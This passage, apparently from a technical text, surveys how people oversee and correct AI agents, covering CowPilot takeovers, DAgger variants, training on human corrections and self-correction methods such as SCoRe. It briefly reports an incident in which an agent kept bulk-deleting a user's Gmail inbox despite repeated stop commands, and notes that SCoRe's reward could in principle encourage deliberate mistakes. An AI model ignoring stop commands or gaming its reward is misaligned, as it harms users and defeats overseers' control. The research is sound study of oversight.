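*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on the same task. The agent highlights the element it is about to use, explains why, and waits up to five seconds. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead. If they pause or reject it, they can act in the browser themselves while the extension records their clicks and typing. GPT-4o then removes irrelevant clicks and rewrites the rest in the agent's action format, with a description of each. When the person presses "resume", the agent reads these actions as part of its history.

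The agent can see from the log what the person did, but it can infer why only if the actions make the reasons obvious. In one example, the agent couldn't find a forum called "space". The person opened the forum, and the agent then resumed and found the right post. The agent needed no explanation because the page it was on already showed what had changed.

Three of the researchers tried the system on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites.

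| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Steps by the person | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 4% | 0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with a person | 81% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Person alone | 89% | 9.9 | 9.9 |

When people performed 15.2% of the steps with GPT-4o, success almost doubled and only 5% of tasks failed. GPT-4o alone had failed 52%. If it would have failed those same tasks again without help, people rescued at least 90% of them and spoiled at most about 10% of the rest. The break-even failure rate would then be below 10%, compared with 82% for the AI critic in the household pilot.

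These users had built the system, though, and the agent is old. A current agent would fail fewer of these tasks, so there would be less to gain from correcting it. The difference between 95% with the agent and 89% without it could also be due to chance. With Llama, people did nearly half the steps themselves and completed slightly fewer tasks than when working alone, so a weak agent saved them work without making the results more reliable.

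People often finished the task themselves. GPT-4o took the final step in 52% of tasks, so people must have taken it in the other 43% that succeeded. The follow-up study, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, found the same variety among 20 users who did 400 tasks with the CowPilot system. One group stepped in early and briefly, and nearly always returned control. A second stepped in late and finished the task themselves, a third alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth rarely intervened.

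On average, people took 1.6 of 8.7 steps (18%) on assigned tasks and 0.9 of 7.0 (13%) on tasks they chose. The paper also reports totals of 1,476 human and 2,748 agent actions, which would make the human share 35%, and doesn't explain the difference. Users took over after mistakes, but also to get past captchas and awkward menus or to prevent an error they had seen the agent make before.

A takeover requires the agent to stop. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) notes that the designer has to decide whether a paused agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how to handle actions it has just completed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, lists failed handoffs among its 12 types of failure. In one case, an agent built on OpenClaw began deleting a user's Gmail inbox in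 bulk and kept going despite repeated commands to stop. If the invoice agent is still writing to the ledger while the accountant corrects it, the two can overwrite each other's entries.

The accountant's edit can also be ambiguous. If they split one payment between two invoices, they may want the agent to split similar payments, or they may have made an exception for one customer. A sentence from the accountant when handing the task back would make clear which they meant. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examines when users expect an agent to adopt their edits, when they expect it to continue independently, and when they want it to leave part of the task to them.

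### Doing the step as well as judging it

Rejecting a step can require much less knowledge than supplying the right one. The accountant can reject the match for payment 3318 after glancing at two dates. To supply the correct match, they have to find the right invoice among the customer's other 11. If they take over the task, they also have to know how the ledger software works.

AI critics show a similar gap. In *From Atomic to Agentic*, Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on worked solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In one task, the model had to find the first wrong step and name the type of error. In another, it had to explain what needed changing and propose the next step. An AI judge then compared the proposal with a reference repair. All scores are out of 100.

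| Model | Locating the error | Explaining the change | Repair score overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.5 | 70.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | 77.2 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 72.9 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.2 | 63.5 | 28.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 19.2 | 53.9 | 24.3 |

All of the 11 models except Llama-4-Maverick scored higher at locating errors than at repairing them. Kuang and colleagues conclude that models can explain why a step needs to change but struggle to turn the explanation into a usable next step.

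The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The two tasks use different measures, so a score of 47 on one isn't comparable with 35 on the other. The repair scores are also odd, because for nine of the 11 models the overall score is 45% of the explanation score, apart from rounding. This would happen if explanations made up 45% of the total and all nine models scored zero on the rest. Such uniform failure is surprising in models that solve nearly all the problems in some mathematics benchmarks. The zeros could also come from a scoring method that rejects valid alternatives to the reference repair.

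These models also had trouble locating errors. The best of them was right 56.5% of the time when deciding whether a solution contained any error. A team that uses an AI critic should therefore test how well it finds errors separately from how well it fixes them. If it is good enough only at finding them, it can trigger a re-run or a retry and leave the repair to the agent or a person.

### When the supplied answer is wrong

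An overseer can supply a wrong answer. In tests of CowPilot, the researchers failed 11% of the tasks they did alone. Such a mistake is also harder to catch than a failed re-run or retry, because the overseer checks the model's new output but usually has nobody to check their answer.

A mistaken rejection also does more harm here than with a re-run, because the overseer may replace a right output with a wrong one. Suppose the accountant from the earlier examples, who catches 90% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, fixes every error they catch but makes a wrong entry in a share m of their mistaken rejections. Each step is then right with probability 0.995 − 0.0475m, and a batch of 20 steps is entirely right with probability (0.995 − 0.0475m)^20.

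| Mistaken rejections that end in a wrong entry | Batches fully right |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 56% |
| All | 34% |

In the last row, the accountant makes the results slightly worse, since the agent alone gets 36% of batches right. The first rows are more realistic if the accountant has to look up the right match before entering it, because the search may show them that the agent's match was correct.

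The agent may not notice the error. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and collected reasoning that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, pasted in the opening of that reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the flawed reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. It did not immediately backtrack, even though nothing in the question supported that answer. The model had written the flawed text itself, so it might notice an accountant's mistake more easily. Models tend to go back to their own answer, which can help here but also works against correct corrections.

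The agent has a better chance to object to an instruction than to a silent replacement, especially if the accountant asks for contrary evidence, as in the earlier rejection message. The harness can also run the same checks on the accountant's entries as on the agent's, such as whether the invoice was open when the payment arrived. If half of the mistaken rejections would otherwise end in a wrong entry, and these checks led the accountant to correct half of those entries, the share of fully correct batches would rise from 56% to 71%.

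## Training the model on the outputs people supply

When the accountant matches payment 3318 to invoice 1029, the harness can save the context the model had read together with the output it should have produced. A developer can later *fine-tune* the model on such pairs, adjusting its weights to make the supplied output more probable in that context. If this works, the accountant won't have to make the same correction next month. People supplied the corrections in most of the game, driving and robot experiments below, while programs or stronger AI models supplied them in the experiments with language-model agents.

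### Why copying correct runs isn't enough

The simplest way to train on an expert's work is *behaviour cloning*. The developer records the expert doing whole tasks, then trains the model to choose the expert's action in every situation that came up. But experts seldom make mistakes, so the records contain few situations that follow a mistake. When the trained model makes a mistake while working alone, it ends up in a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

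This is the covariate shift mentioned earlier, and it builds up over a run. If an invoice agent is trained only on perfect ledgers, for example, its training data has no examples of an accountant tracing a missing payment back to an earlier mistake.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured the shift in coding agents trained to copy Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At each turn, they converted the run's whole history into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the agents' histories with Claude's. The gap narrowed slightly until about turn 10, widened sharply until turn 30, and kept growing after that.

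Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a worst-case bound on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the model's average error rate per step, measured in situations from the expert's own runs. The model's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

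T²ε

For the invoice agent, T is 20. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 20² × 0.01 = 4, equivalent to four completely wrong steps per batch. Multiplying 20 steps by a 1% error rate gives only 0.2.

The bound is so much higher because it covers the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 1% over 20 steps then means a 20% chance of an error at step 1. A model that never recovers can lose all 20 steps, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4 steps. If the errors are spread evenly across the steps, the expected loss is at most 2.1 steps. In either case, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the maximum expected loss.

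### DAgger: labelling the situations the model reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works like this:

1. The expert does some tasks, and the developer trains a first model on those runs.
2. The model attempts tasks itself.
3. For every situation the model reached, the expert gives the action they would have taken there. These labels don't change the run, which has already continued from the model's own actions, mistakes included.
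4. The developer adds the new pairs of situation and label to all the earlier ones.
5. The developer trains a new model on the pooled data and goes back to step 2.
6. After several rounds, the developer keeps the model that does best on a validation test.

An optional variant randomly replaces some of the model's actions with the expert's in the early rounds, so that a weak model doesn't spend whole runs in hopeless situations.

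With DAgger, the bound on the extra cost is of order

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the models reach during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 20 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is 0.2 if u is 1, 0.4 if u is 2, and 4 if u is 20. When u is 20, DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for copying.

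The size of u depends on how easily somebody can recover from a mistake. An accountant can reverse a wrong ledger entry in a step or two, so u is small. But if a wrong entry locks the ledger for the rest of the batch, u can be close to 20.

These numbers show how the possible damage grows with the length of the task, but they aren't forecasts. The full theorem adds a constant that doesn't depend on T and could easily exceed 0.2. The two error rates also differ, since a model that gets 1% of steps wrong in clean ledgers will probably get more wrong in messy ones.

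Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A human expert supplied the steering. Behaviour cloning didn't improve with more laps of data, because the expert's laps were all much alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

They also trained a model to play Super Mario Bros., using a planning program as the expert. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the program always jumped well before reaching one, so its runs never showed how to get over an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger collected labels for those positions, and the player learned to get unstuck.

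### When plain copying does better than the bound suggests

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the damage from copying need not grow with T². In the worked example, the model departs from the expert in at most 20% of runs, and each departure costs at most 20. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a departure anywhere in the run doesn't depend on the length of the task. It depends on how many expert runs the model learns from and how many candidate models the training has to choose among. Since a departure still costs at most T, the extra cost is of order

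T · log|Π| / n

where n is the number of expert runs and |Π| is the number of candidate models. The comparable guarantee for DAgger is u times this, which is no improvement unless u is below 1.

The proof applies to training with the *logarithmic loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the expert's action. Language models normally train on this loss, so the result is relevant to agents. The proof assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that a single model handles every step, and that some candidate model reproduces the expert exactly. If the expert's choices vary, the T² growth can return, although a condition similar to a small u can prevent it.

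The last assumption is doubtful for the agents here. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large one's outputs. A person may also act on information that the model never receives. The accountant, for example, relied on a phone call in which the customer confirmed invoice 1029, and no model can learn to infer that call from the ledger.

In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, models trained to imitate experts, which were themselves trained programs, did no worse on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues still expect interactive methods like DAgger to help in practice, and they suspect the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. So whether an agent needs labels from its own runs has to be tested by experiment.

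### Why people label badly when they aren't in control

In DAgger, the expert has to say what they would do in a situation while the model does something else. A planning program can do this easily, but a person steering a car can't do it well. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that people steer by watching how the car responds. If their steering has no effect because the model is driving, they get no feedback on it. If control switches at random between person and model, the car seems to respond late, and people tend to overcorrect. The model then learns from labels that differ from how the person would really drive.

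In HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, the person decides who is in control. The model drives until the person thinks it has entered an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions from these recoveries go into the training data, where they join the person's original demonstrations. (In other methods, the robot decides when to ask for help.)

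Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars to avoid. Each method started from the same model, trained on 10,000 of the driver's actions, and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the driver had control least often. Kelly and colleagues then tested the methods on a real car with simulated obstacles.

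| Training method | Collisions | Times the car left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

The reported rates imply that each of the first two methods was tested over only about a kilometre of driving, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could easily be due to chance. The difference between behaviour cloning and the other two is more convincing.

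Lag is mostly not a problem for an accountant, because they can take as long as they like while the agent is paused, but the lack of feedback still is. The accountant can see what their own entry leads to if they take over in the ledger, but not if they label the steps of a finished batch. Taking over, as users do in CowPilot, is close to HG-DAgger, and the recorded clicks could be used as training data in the same way.

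### Learning from a few nudges or a sentence

An accountant corrects a handful of steps in a month, far fewer than the thousands of actions in the driving experiment. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on a number of corrections closer to the accountant's. They first taught a robot four tabletop tasks, such as pouring and inserting a part, with eight demonstrations of each. For each task, they then picked four starting positions or objects on which the robot nearly always failed. A person used a virtual-reality controller to nudge the robot towards the right movement, and the researchers recorded ten corrected runs for each position or object.

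FlowCorrect leaves the original model unchanged. It trains a small add-on of about 10,000 parameters and a gate that activates it only in situations like the corrected ones. The training data also include a few runs that succeeded without correction. The table shows average success across the four tasks.

| Training on the corrections | Corrected hard cases | 30 ordinary positions |
|---|---|---|
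| None | 3% | 50% |
| FlowCorrect | 84% | 65% |
| FlowCorrect without the gate | 71% | 54% |
| FlowCorrect without the successful runs | 82% | 56% |
| Retraining the whole model | 92% | 58% |
| Retraining without the successful runs | 90% | 37% |

Retraining the whole model on corrections alone fixed the hard cases but lowered success elsewhere from 50% to 37%. A developer who tested only the corrected cases would have missed this drop. Similarly, an invoice agent trained only on disputed payments might start disputing ordinary ones.

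FlowCorrect did poorly when two nearby positions needed corrections in different directions. In one such case it succeeded in three of ten attempts, because the model applied the other position's correction. An invoice agent may have similar trouble if one customer pays in advance and another, with similar invoices, never does.

The quality of the corrections matters too. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a robot combine the person's movement with its own during a correction, and trained it on the combined movement. After five rounds of corrections by two of the researchers, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts to stow a can in a cupboard, compared with 40% using HG-DAgger. For scooping almonds, the rates were 50% and 15%. Corrections from 14 novices helped less, and with HG-DAgger they reduced success at scooping to zero. The method won't transfer to an agent that matches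 payments to invoices, because it can't match a payment to a mixture of two invoices, but unskilled corrections might also help such an agent less or even make it worse.

Sometimes the person can only say what went wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, built a system called OLAF to train robots on such comments. The user stops the robot and explains, in a typed comment in the experiments, that it should have moved further left, for example. GPT-4 uses the comment and the positions of the objects to pick the best-fitting movement from a short list.

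Because people take a second or two to notice a mistake, OLAF replaces what the robot did in the moments just before the stop with this movement. The robot then trains on the altered record, which can teach it to avoid the mistake, whereas a takeover teaches it how to recover.

Average success on four simulated tasks was 46% after training on the unaltered runs and 64% after training on the same runs with typed corrections alone. GPT-4 raised it to 55% without seeing the user's comment, so only about half of the 18-point gain came from what the person wrote.

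The unaltered runs were a weak comparison because they contained the robot's mistakes. On a real robot, a policy trained on an unaltered record repeated the recorded mistake of opening the gripper and dropping the object, even though the record also showed a person correcting the result. Training on the altered record raised success from 35% to 74% on one task and from 53% to 71% on another.

### Letting an expert finish the agent's run

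Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents, using a stronger model as the expert. The model being trained, called the *student*, starts to fix a bug. At a random turn between 0 and 30, the harness hands the run to the expert, which finishes it without being told that another model wrote the earlier steps. The researchers call the result an *on-policy expert correction*, because the expert works from a situation the student created. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns. The expert then took over, found the bug and fixed it.

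The training data included only runs whose final code passed the tests, and excluded runs in which an agent got stuck repeating itself. The student was then trained only on the expert's steps. The student's own steps stayed in the context, but training didn't make them more probable.

The main test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert and a 32-billion-parameter student that had already learned from 2,000 full expert runs. The table shows the student's success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The scores are only useful for comparing training methods, because the students were small open-weight models and today's leading coding agents are much stronger.

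| Further training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| As for 40.0%, but also training on the student's steps | 31.8% |
| As for 40.0%, but keeping the repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The third and fifth rows matter most for anyone collecting corrections. The mixture that included takeovers did better than full expert runs alone, with about two-thirds as many runs. Training on the student's steps as well removed almost all of the gain, even though every run had ended in working code. Those steps include the ones where the student went off track and the expert had to take over, and training on them makes the student more likely to go off track.

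The difference between 40.0% and 36.0% is 20 issues out of 500, so some of it may be chance. The loss from training on the student's steps is twice as large and harder to attribute to chance, although a student with 7 billion parameters showed no such loss. Repetitive runs made up less than 4% of the larger student's takeover data but lowered its score by 3.6 points, so a successful run isn't always good training data.

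Later takeovers helped more than early ones, but by at most 1.6 points. The approach would take a lot of work if the expert were a person, because the accountant would have to finish every batch they took over.

### Labelling every step of a mixed run

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) kept closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, the harness randomly carries out either the student's action or the teacher's, choosing the teacher's less often as training goes on. Either way, the teacher writes what it would do in that situation, and the student trains only on what the teacher wrote. The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion.

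They compared this with several other ways of training on the same kind of task, again on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful full runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's own runs, with the teacher scoring every word | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts and teacher finishes, with teacher labels throughout | 24.5% | 27.3% |
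| Control varies by turn, with teacher labels throughout | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Switching control turn by turn scored highest for both students, 2.5 to 2.8 points above handing the rest of the run to the teacher. Reinforcement learning used far fewer tasks than the other methods, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well that approach works.

The researchers also measured the 4B student's disagreement with the teacher in situations the student had reached itself. With copying, disagreement fell at first and then rose as training continued, which is what covariate shift would produce. In the mixed runs, it fell and stayed low.

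Early in training, the mixed runs also did better than the student's own runs with teacher scores. A weak student rarely gets far enough into a task for the teacher's advice to be useful, and the teacher's turns get it that far. The drawback is that an accountant overseeing the agent would have to write 20 correct steps per batch, most of them for steps the agent had already got right.

### Concentrating corrections on the decisive mistakes

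*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a smaller set of steps worth correcting. It defines a *pivotal mistake* as an action that lengthens the shortest remaining route to success or makes success impossible. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, a program that knows the full state of the house can identify these mistakes exactly. Three models with 8 to 235 billion parameters failed 262 tasks between them, and 59% of those runs contained a pivotal mistake. The first pivotal mistake typically came around turn 8 to 12 of 30.

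They then replayed 72 failed runs by the smallest model, with different responses to the first pivotal mistake:

| Response | Replays that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Re-run of the mistaken step | 7% |
| Best action supplied at a random later step | 17% |
| Best action supplied in place of the mistake | 59% |
| Mistake left in place, best action supplied at the next two steps | 58% |

Re-running the step didn't help here because the model made nearly the same choice each time. Supplying the right action worked far better, and so did guiding the model for two steps after the mistake. However, the program that supplied the actions had complete information about the house, so these rates are closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary overseer could achieve.

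A common training method, in which the model gets feedback on each word of its own attempts, worked poorly on these mistakes. After training, the model almost never repeated the exact action that had gone wrong, but at each pivotal step it still had less than a 1% chance of choosing the best action.

The mathematics explains why. If the model trains on actions it samples itself, the expected push towards the right action is

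p · (w − w̄)

where p is the probability that the model picks the right action, w is the score that action receives, and w̄ is the average score of the actions the model picks. If p is 0.001, the push is tiny, however good the score. A supplied correction removes this obstacle, because the right action enters the training data whether or not the model would have found it.

PivotOPD, the training method that He and colleagues propose, works without the all-knowing program. A teacher model reads each finished run, picks out likely pivotal mistakes, and names a better action for each. It also names the best action for the next step or two after the mistake. A copy of the student, rather than the teacher, writes the full response, using the named action as a hint. The student then trains to respond as that copy would, but without seeing the hint. One part of the training teaches the student to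 avoid the mistake, and the other teaches it to recover afterwards.

On ALFWorld, a student with 1.7 billion parameters reached 73.7%, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other methods, and a student with 8 billion parameters reached 93.0%, compared with 90.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a student from another model family gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 points from the common method.

Placing the same hints at random steps lowered the smaller student's ALFWorld score to 62.6%, so the choice of steps mattered a lot. Training only to avoid mistakes gave 72.5%, close to the full method. Recovery training made a larger difference in the web shop, where it raised the best validation score by 21.5 points.

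This division of labour could suit a human overseer. An accountant, for example, would name the right invoice, and the model would write the reasoning and the tool request. The resulting text would also be close to what the model produces itself. In Macar and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, such sentences had a more lasting effect on the model's behaviour than hand-written ones. But none of these experiments tested PivotOPD with human corrections.

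### Which tokens to train on after a correction

A language model trains on *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up its text. The experiments support a simple default: let the model read everything that led up to the correction, but train it only on the tokens that the overseer or another trusted expert supplied. In the training formula, each token gets a *mask* m, which is 1 if the model should learn to produce it and 0 if not:

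loss = −Σ m · log π(token | everything before it)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the token. A token with m = 0 still affects the result, because the model reads it before it predicts later tokens.

Suppose the invoice agent made a wrong match at step 4, and the accountant noticed at step 11 and repaired the ledger.

| Part of the record | Does the model read it? | Does it train on it? |
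|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool results | Yes | No |
| The agent's steps 1 to 3 | Yes | No, by default |
| The wrong match at step 4 | Only when learning the repair | No |
| The correct match for step 4 | When learning to avoid the mistake | Yes |
| The agent's steps 5 to 11 | Only when learning the repair | No, by default |
| The accountant's repair | When learning the repair | Yes |

This correction gives two training examples. In the first, the ledger is as it was before step 4 and the target is the correct match, while in the second, the ledger contains the mistake and the target is the repair. A harness that rolls back and deletes the rejected step loses the second example unless it keeps a copy. An accountant who always catches mistakes immediately can write an occasional repair in a copy of the ledger to give the model some practice repairing its own errors.

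If the agent's argument for the old invoice still precedes the corrected action, training on it teaches the model to argue for one invoice and choose another. The developer should at least mask the argument. It is better to remove it and have the model write a new one from the accountant's answer, as in PivotOPD, provided somebody checks that the new argument is sound.

The context must also contain the evidence for the answer. If the accountant chose invoice 1029 because of a phone call, a note of the call should appear in the context before the correction. If there is no such note, the developer should leave the example out, because it would train the model to choose an invoice that nothing in the ledger supports.

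Corrections shouldn't be the only training data. The robots in the FlowCorrect experiments kept more of their earlier skill when the data included their own successful runs. For language-model agents, full expert runs look safer, because Lauffer and colleagues found that training their larger student model only on its own successful runs made it much worse. The developer can then test the new model on both the payments the old one got wrong and the batches it handled well.

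## Learning from verdicts, successful retries and stored notes

An overseer who never writes a correct answer still produces training data. A re-run or retry that ends in approval leaves a rejected output, an approved output and sometimes a reason. Both outputs are on-policy, meaning the model being corrected generated them. A developer can train on this record, or the harness can store the reason as a note without changing the weights. Most of the verdicts in the experiments below came from answer keys, programs or AI models. The verdicts came from people in OpenAI's mathematics study and in the work on real robots, and one study of notes uses a real user's corrections.

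### One rejected match and one approved match

Suppose the agent matched payment 3318 to invoice 1052, which was rejected, and on a retry it picks invoice 1029, which the accountant approves. Before any training, the model gave invoice 1052 a probability of 0.6, invoice 1029 a probability of 0.3, and all other invoices a combined 0.1. Let x be the context before the step, y⁻ the rejected output and y⁺ the approved one.

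The developer can train the model to imitate the approved output with the same loss as for a supplied correction, here −log π(y⁺ | x). This raises the probability of 1029 and ignores the rejected match. To use both outputs, the developer can train on them as a *preference pair*. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))])

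π₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model's probabilities. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which starts at 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. If training moves them to 0.7 and 0.2, the ratio is 3.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 (with β at 0.1). The loss falls just as far if they move to 0.2 and 0.057, but then the agent picks some other invoice 74% of the time. Adding the imitation loss guards against this.

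If the developer has only a verdict, they can give the rejected step a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then use reinforcement learning to raise the expected total. This makes the rejected output less likely but doesn't teach the model what to do instead, so the lost probability goes to other outputs, which may also be wrong.

The reason can provide a training signal too. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares the probability of each token in the rejected output with and without the user's complaint, o, in the context:

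log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

If the accountant's message lowers the probability of "1052" from 0.6 to 0.05, the signal for that token is about −2.5. The signal for the payment number, which was right, is close to zero. The difference shows which part of the output was wrong, provided the model interprets the complaint correctly.

When a step is re-run, the rejected and approved outputs come from the same context, so the pair is ready to use. In a retry, the approved output follows a rejection message, so the developer has to remove that message from the context and check the output for references to it, such as "I have corrected the match".

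Mistaken verdicts affect these methods differently. About half of the accountant's rejections are mistaken, so many of the resulting pairs contain the same match twice, and identical outputs cancel out in the preference loss. Penalties don't cancel, and about half of them fall on right steps. Training on the rejected steps alone also loses the difference in how often the accountant rejects right and wrong matches. If the developer trains on the accepted steps too, the average reward reflects that difference, at −0.05 for a right match and −0.9 for a wrong one.

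### Avoiding an error and repairing it

As with a supplied correction, the same pair can teach the model either to avoid the error or to repair it. Here, though, the context for a repair includes the accountant's rejection, so the model learns to repair an error after being told about it.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared these formats. Four open-weight models attempted customer-service tasks and purchases in a simulated web shop. An AI expert with access to reference information about each task marked the wrong steps, explained each error and wrote a corrected action. Although the expert supplied these corrections, a developer could format an approved retry in the same ways. The table gives the average success rate across the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

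| What the model reads in training | What it learns to write | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 42.8% |
| The context without the mistake | The corrected action | 51.2% |
| The mistake and a rejection | The corrected action | 52.5% |
| The mistake and a rejection | The explanation | 57.4% |
| The mistake and a rejection | The explanation, then the corrected action | 59.5% |

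Nobody told the agents about their mistakes during the test, so learning to explain errors also helped them avoid errors. Unlike a corrected action, which fits only one case, an explanation probably states a rule that applies to others. The average advantage over corrected actions alone was 8 points, much of it from one model's 27-point gain in the web shop, and the median was about 6 points. The expert's knowledge also mattered, because without the reference information, success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average for the three smaller models. An accountant who writes a sound reason with each rejection is therefore producing useful training data, and the harness should save it.

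Earlier research focused on models correcting their answers without a verdict. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems and then review its answers without being told whether they were right. They compared their training method, SCoRe, with several others. The last two columns give the share of all problems.

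| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating the model's own successful repairs | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus cases where both answers were right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus cases where both answers were right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
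| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Models trained by imitation learned to repair the mistakes in the training data but got worse at repairing their own, which is another case of covariate shift. They also learned to leave their answers almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had the same problem, because a model can get full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

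SCoRe first trains the second answer while holding the first close to the original model's, so that the two don't become copies of each other. It then trains both, with a bonus for improvement:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, two right answers earn 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1. Any α above 1 rewards fixing a wrong first answer more than giving two right answers, so the formula could in principle encourage deliberate mistakes. In the experiment, first answers still became more accurate.

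Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, rather than from correcting more mistakes. Keeping right answers matters for retries too, since the agent should sometimes stand by an answer that the accountant has rejected.

### Training on retries from the first wrong step

In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) extended training on retries to agents. After a failed run, the model picks the earliest step that appears wrong and writes a remark about it. The harness returns to that step, keeping everything before it, and the model retries with the remark in its context. The model gets up to three attempts in all. No person takes part, so the model may misidentify the first mistake.

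The method passes 0.6 of a later attempt's reward back to the failed run, but only to the steps before the one the model identified as the mistake. Suppose the invoice agent fails a batch because of a wrong match at step 4, and a retry from there succeeds. If success is worth 1 and rewards don't shrink over the course of a run, steps 1 to 3 of the failed run earn 0.6, while step 4 and the steps after it earn nothing. Without this restriction, the wrong match would also earn 0.6, because a later attempt corrected it.

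The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning (GiGPO) and with a method that restarts the whole task after a reflection (MetaRL). All three trained the same 4-billion-parameter model. The figures show how often the model succeeded within one attempt and within three.

| Tasks | GiGPO | MetaRL | Retry from the blamed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household | 85.9%; 89.8% | 82.0%; 86.7% | 89.8%; 94.5% |
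| Web shop | 67.9%; 82.6% | 63.2%; 75.2% | 66.7%; 83.8% |
| Minesweeper | 42.2%; 48.4% | 39.8%; 61.5% | 48.4%; 78.1% |
| Simulated science experiments | 78.9%; 89.8% | 94.5%; 98.4% | 98.4%; 100% |

Success within three attempts improved most, but first attempts also improved on three of the four sets of tasks. Removing the division of credit lowered success within three attempts from 78.1% to 54.6% in Minesweeper, but only from 94.5% to 91.8% in the household tasks. It is less clear how much interaction the method saves, because the paper reports a saving of about 42% over full restarts in its summary but 13.5% in its comparison across tasks.

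An accountant who names the faulty step and gives a reason tells the model what it had to work out for itself here.

### When the approval is wrong

All these methods assume that an approved output is right. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. A model with 0.6 billion parameters worked in the web shop by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge approved. A rejected attempt got one retry, with the user's comment as a hint. If the retry succeeded, it became an example to imitate, with the hint removed, and one half of a preference pair.

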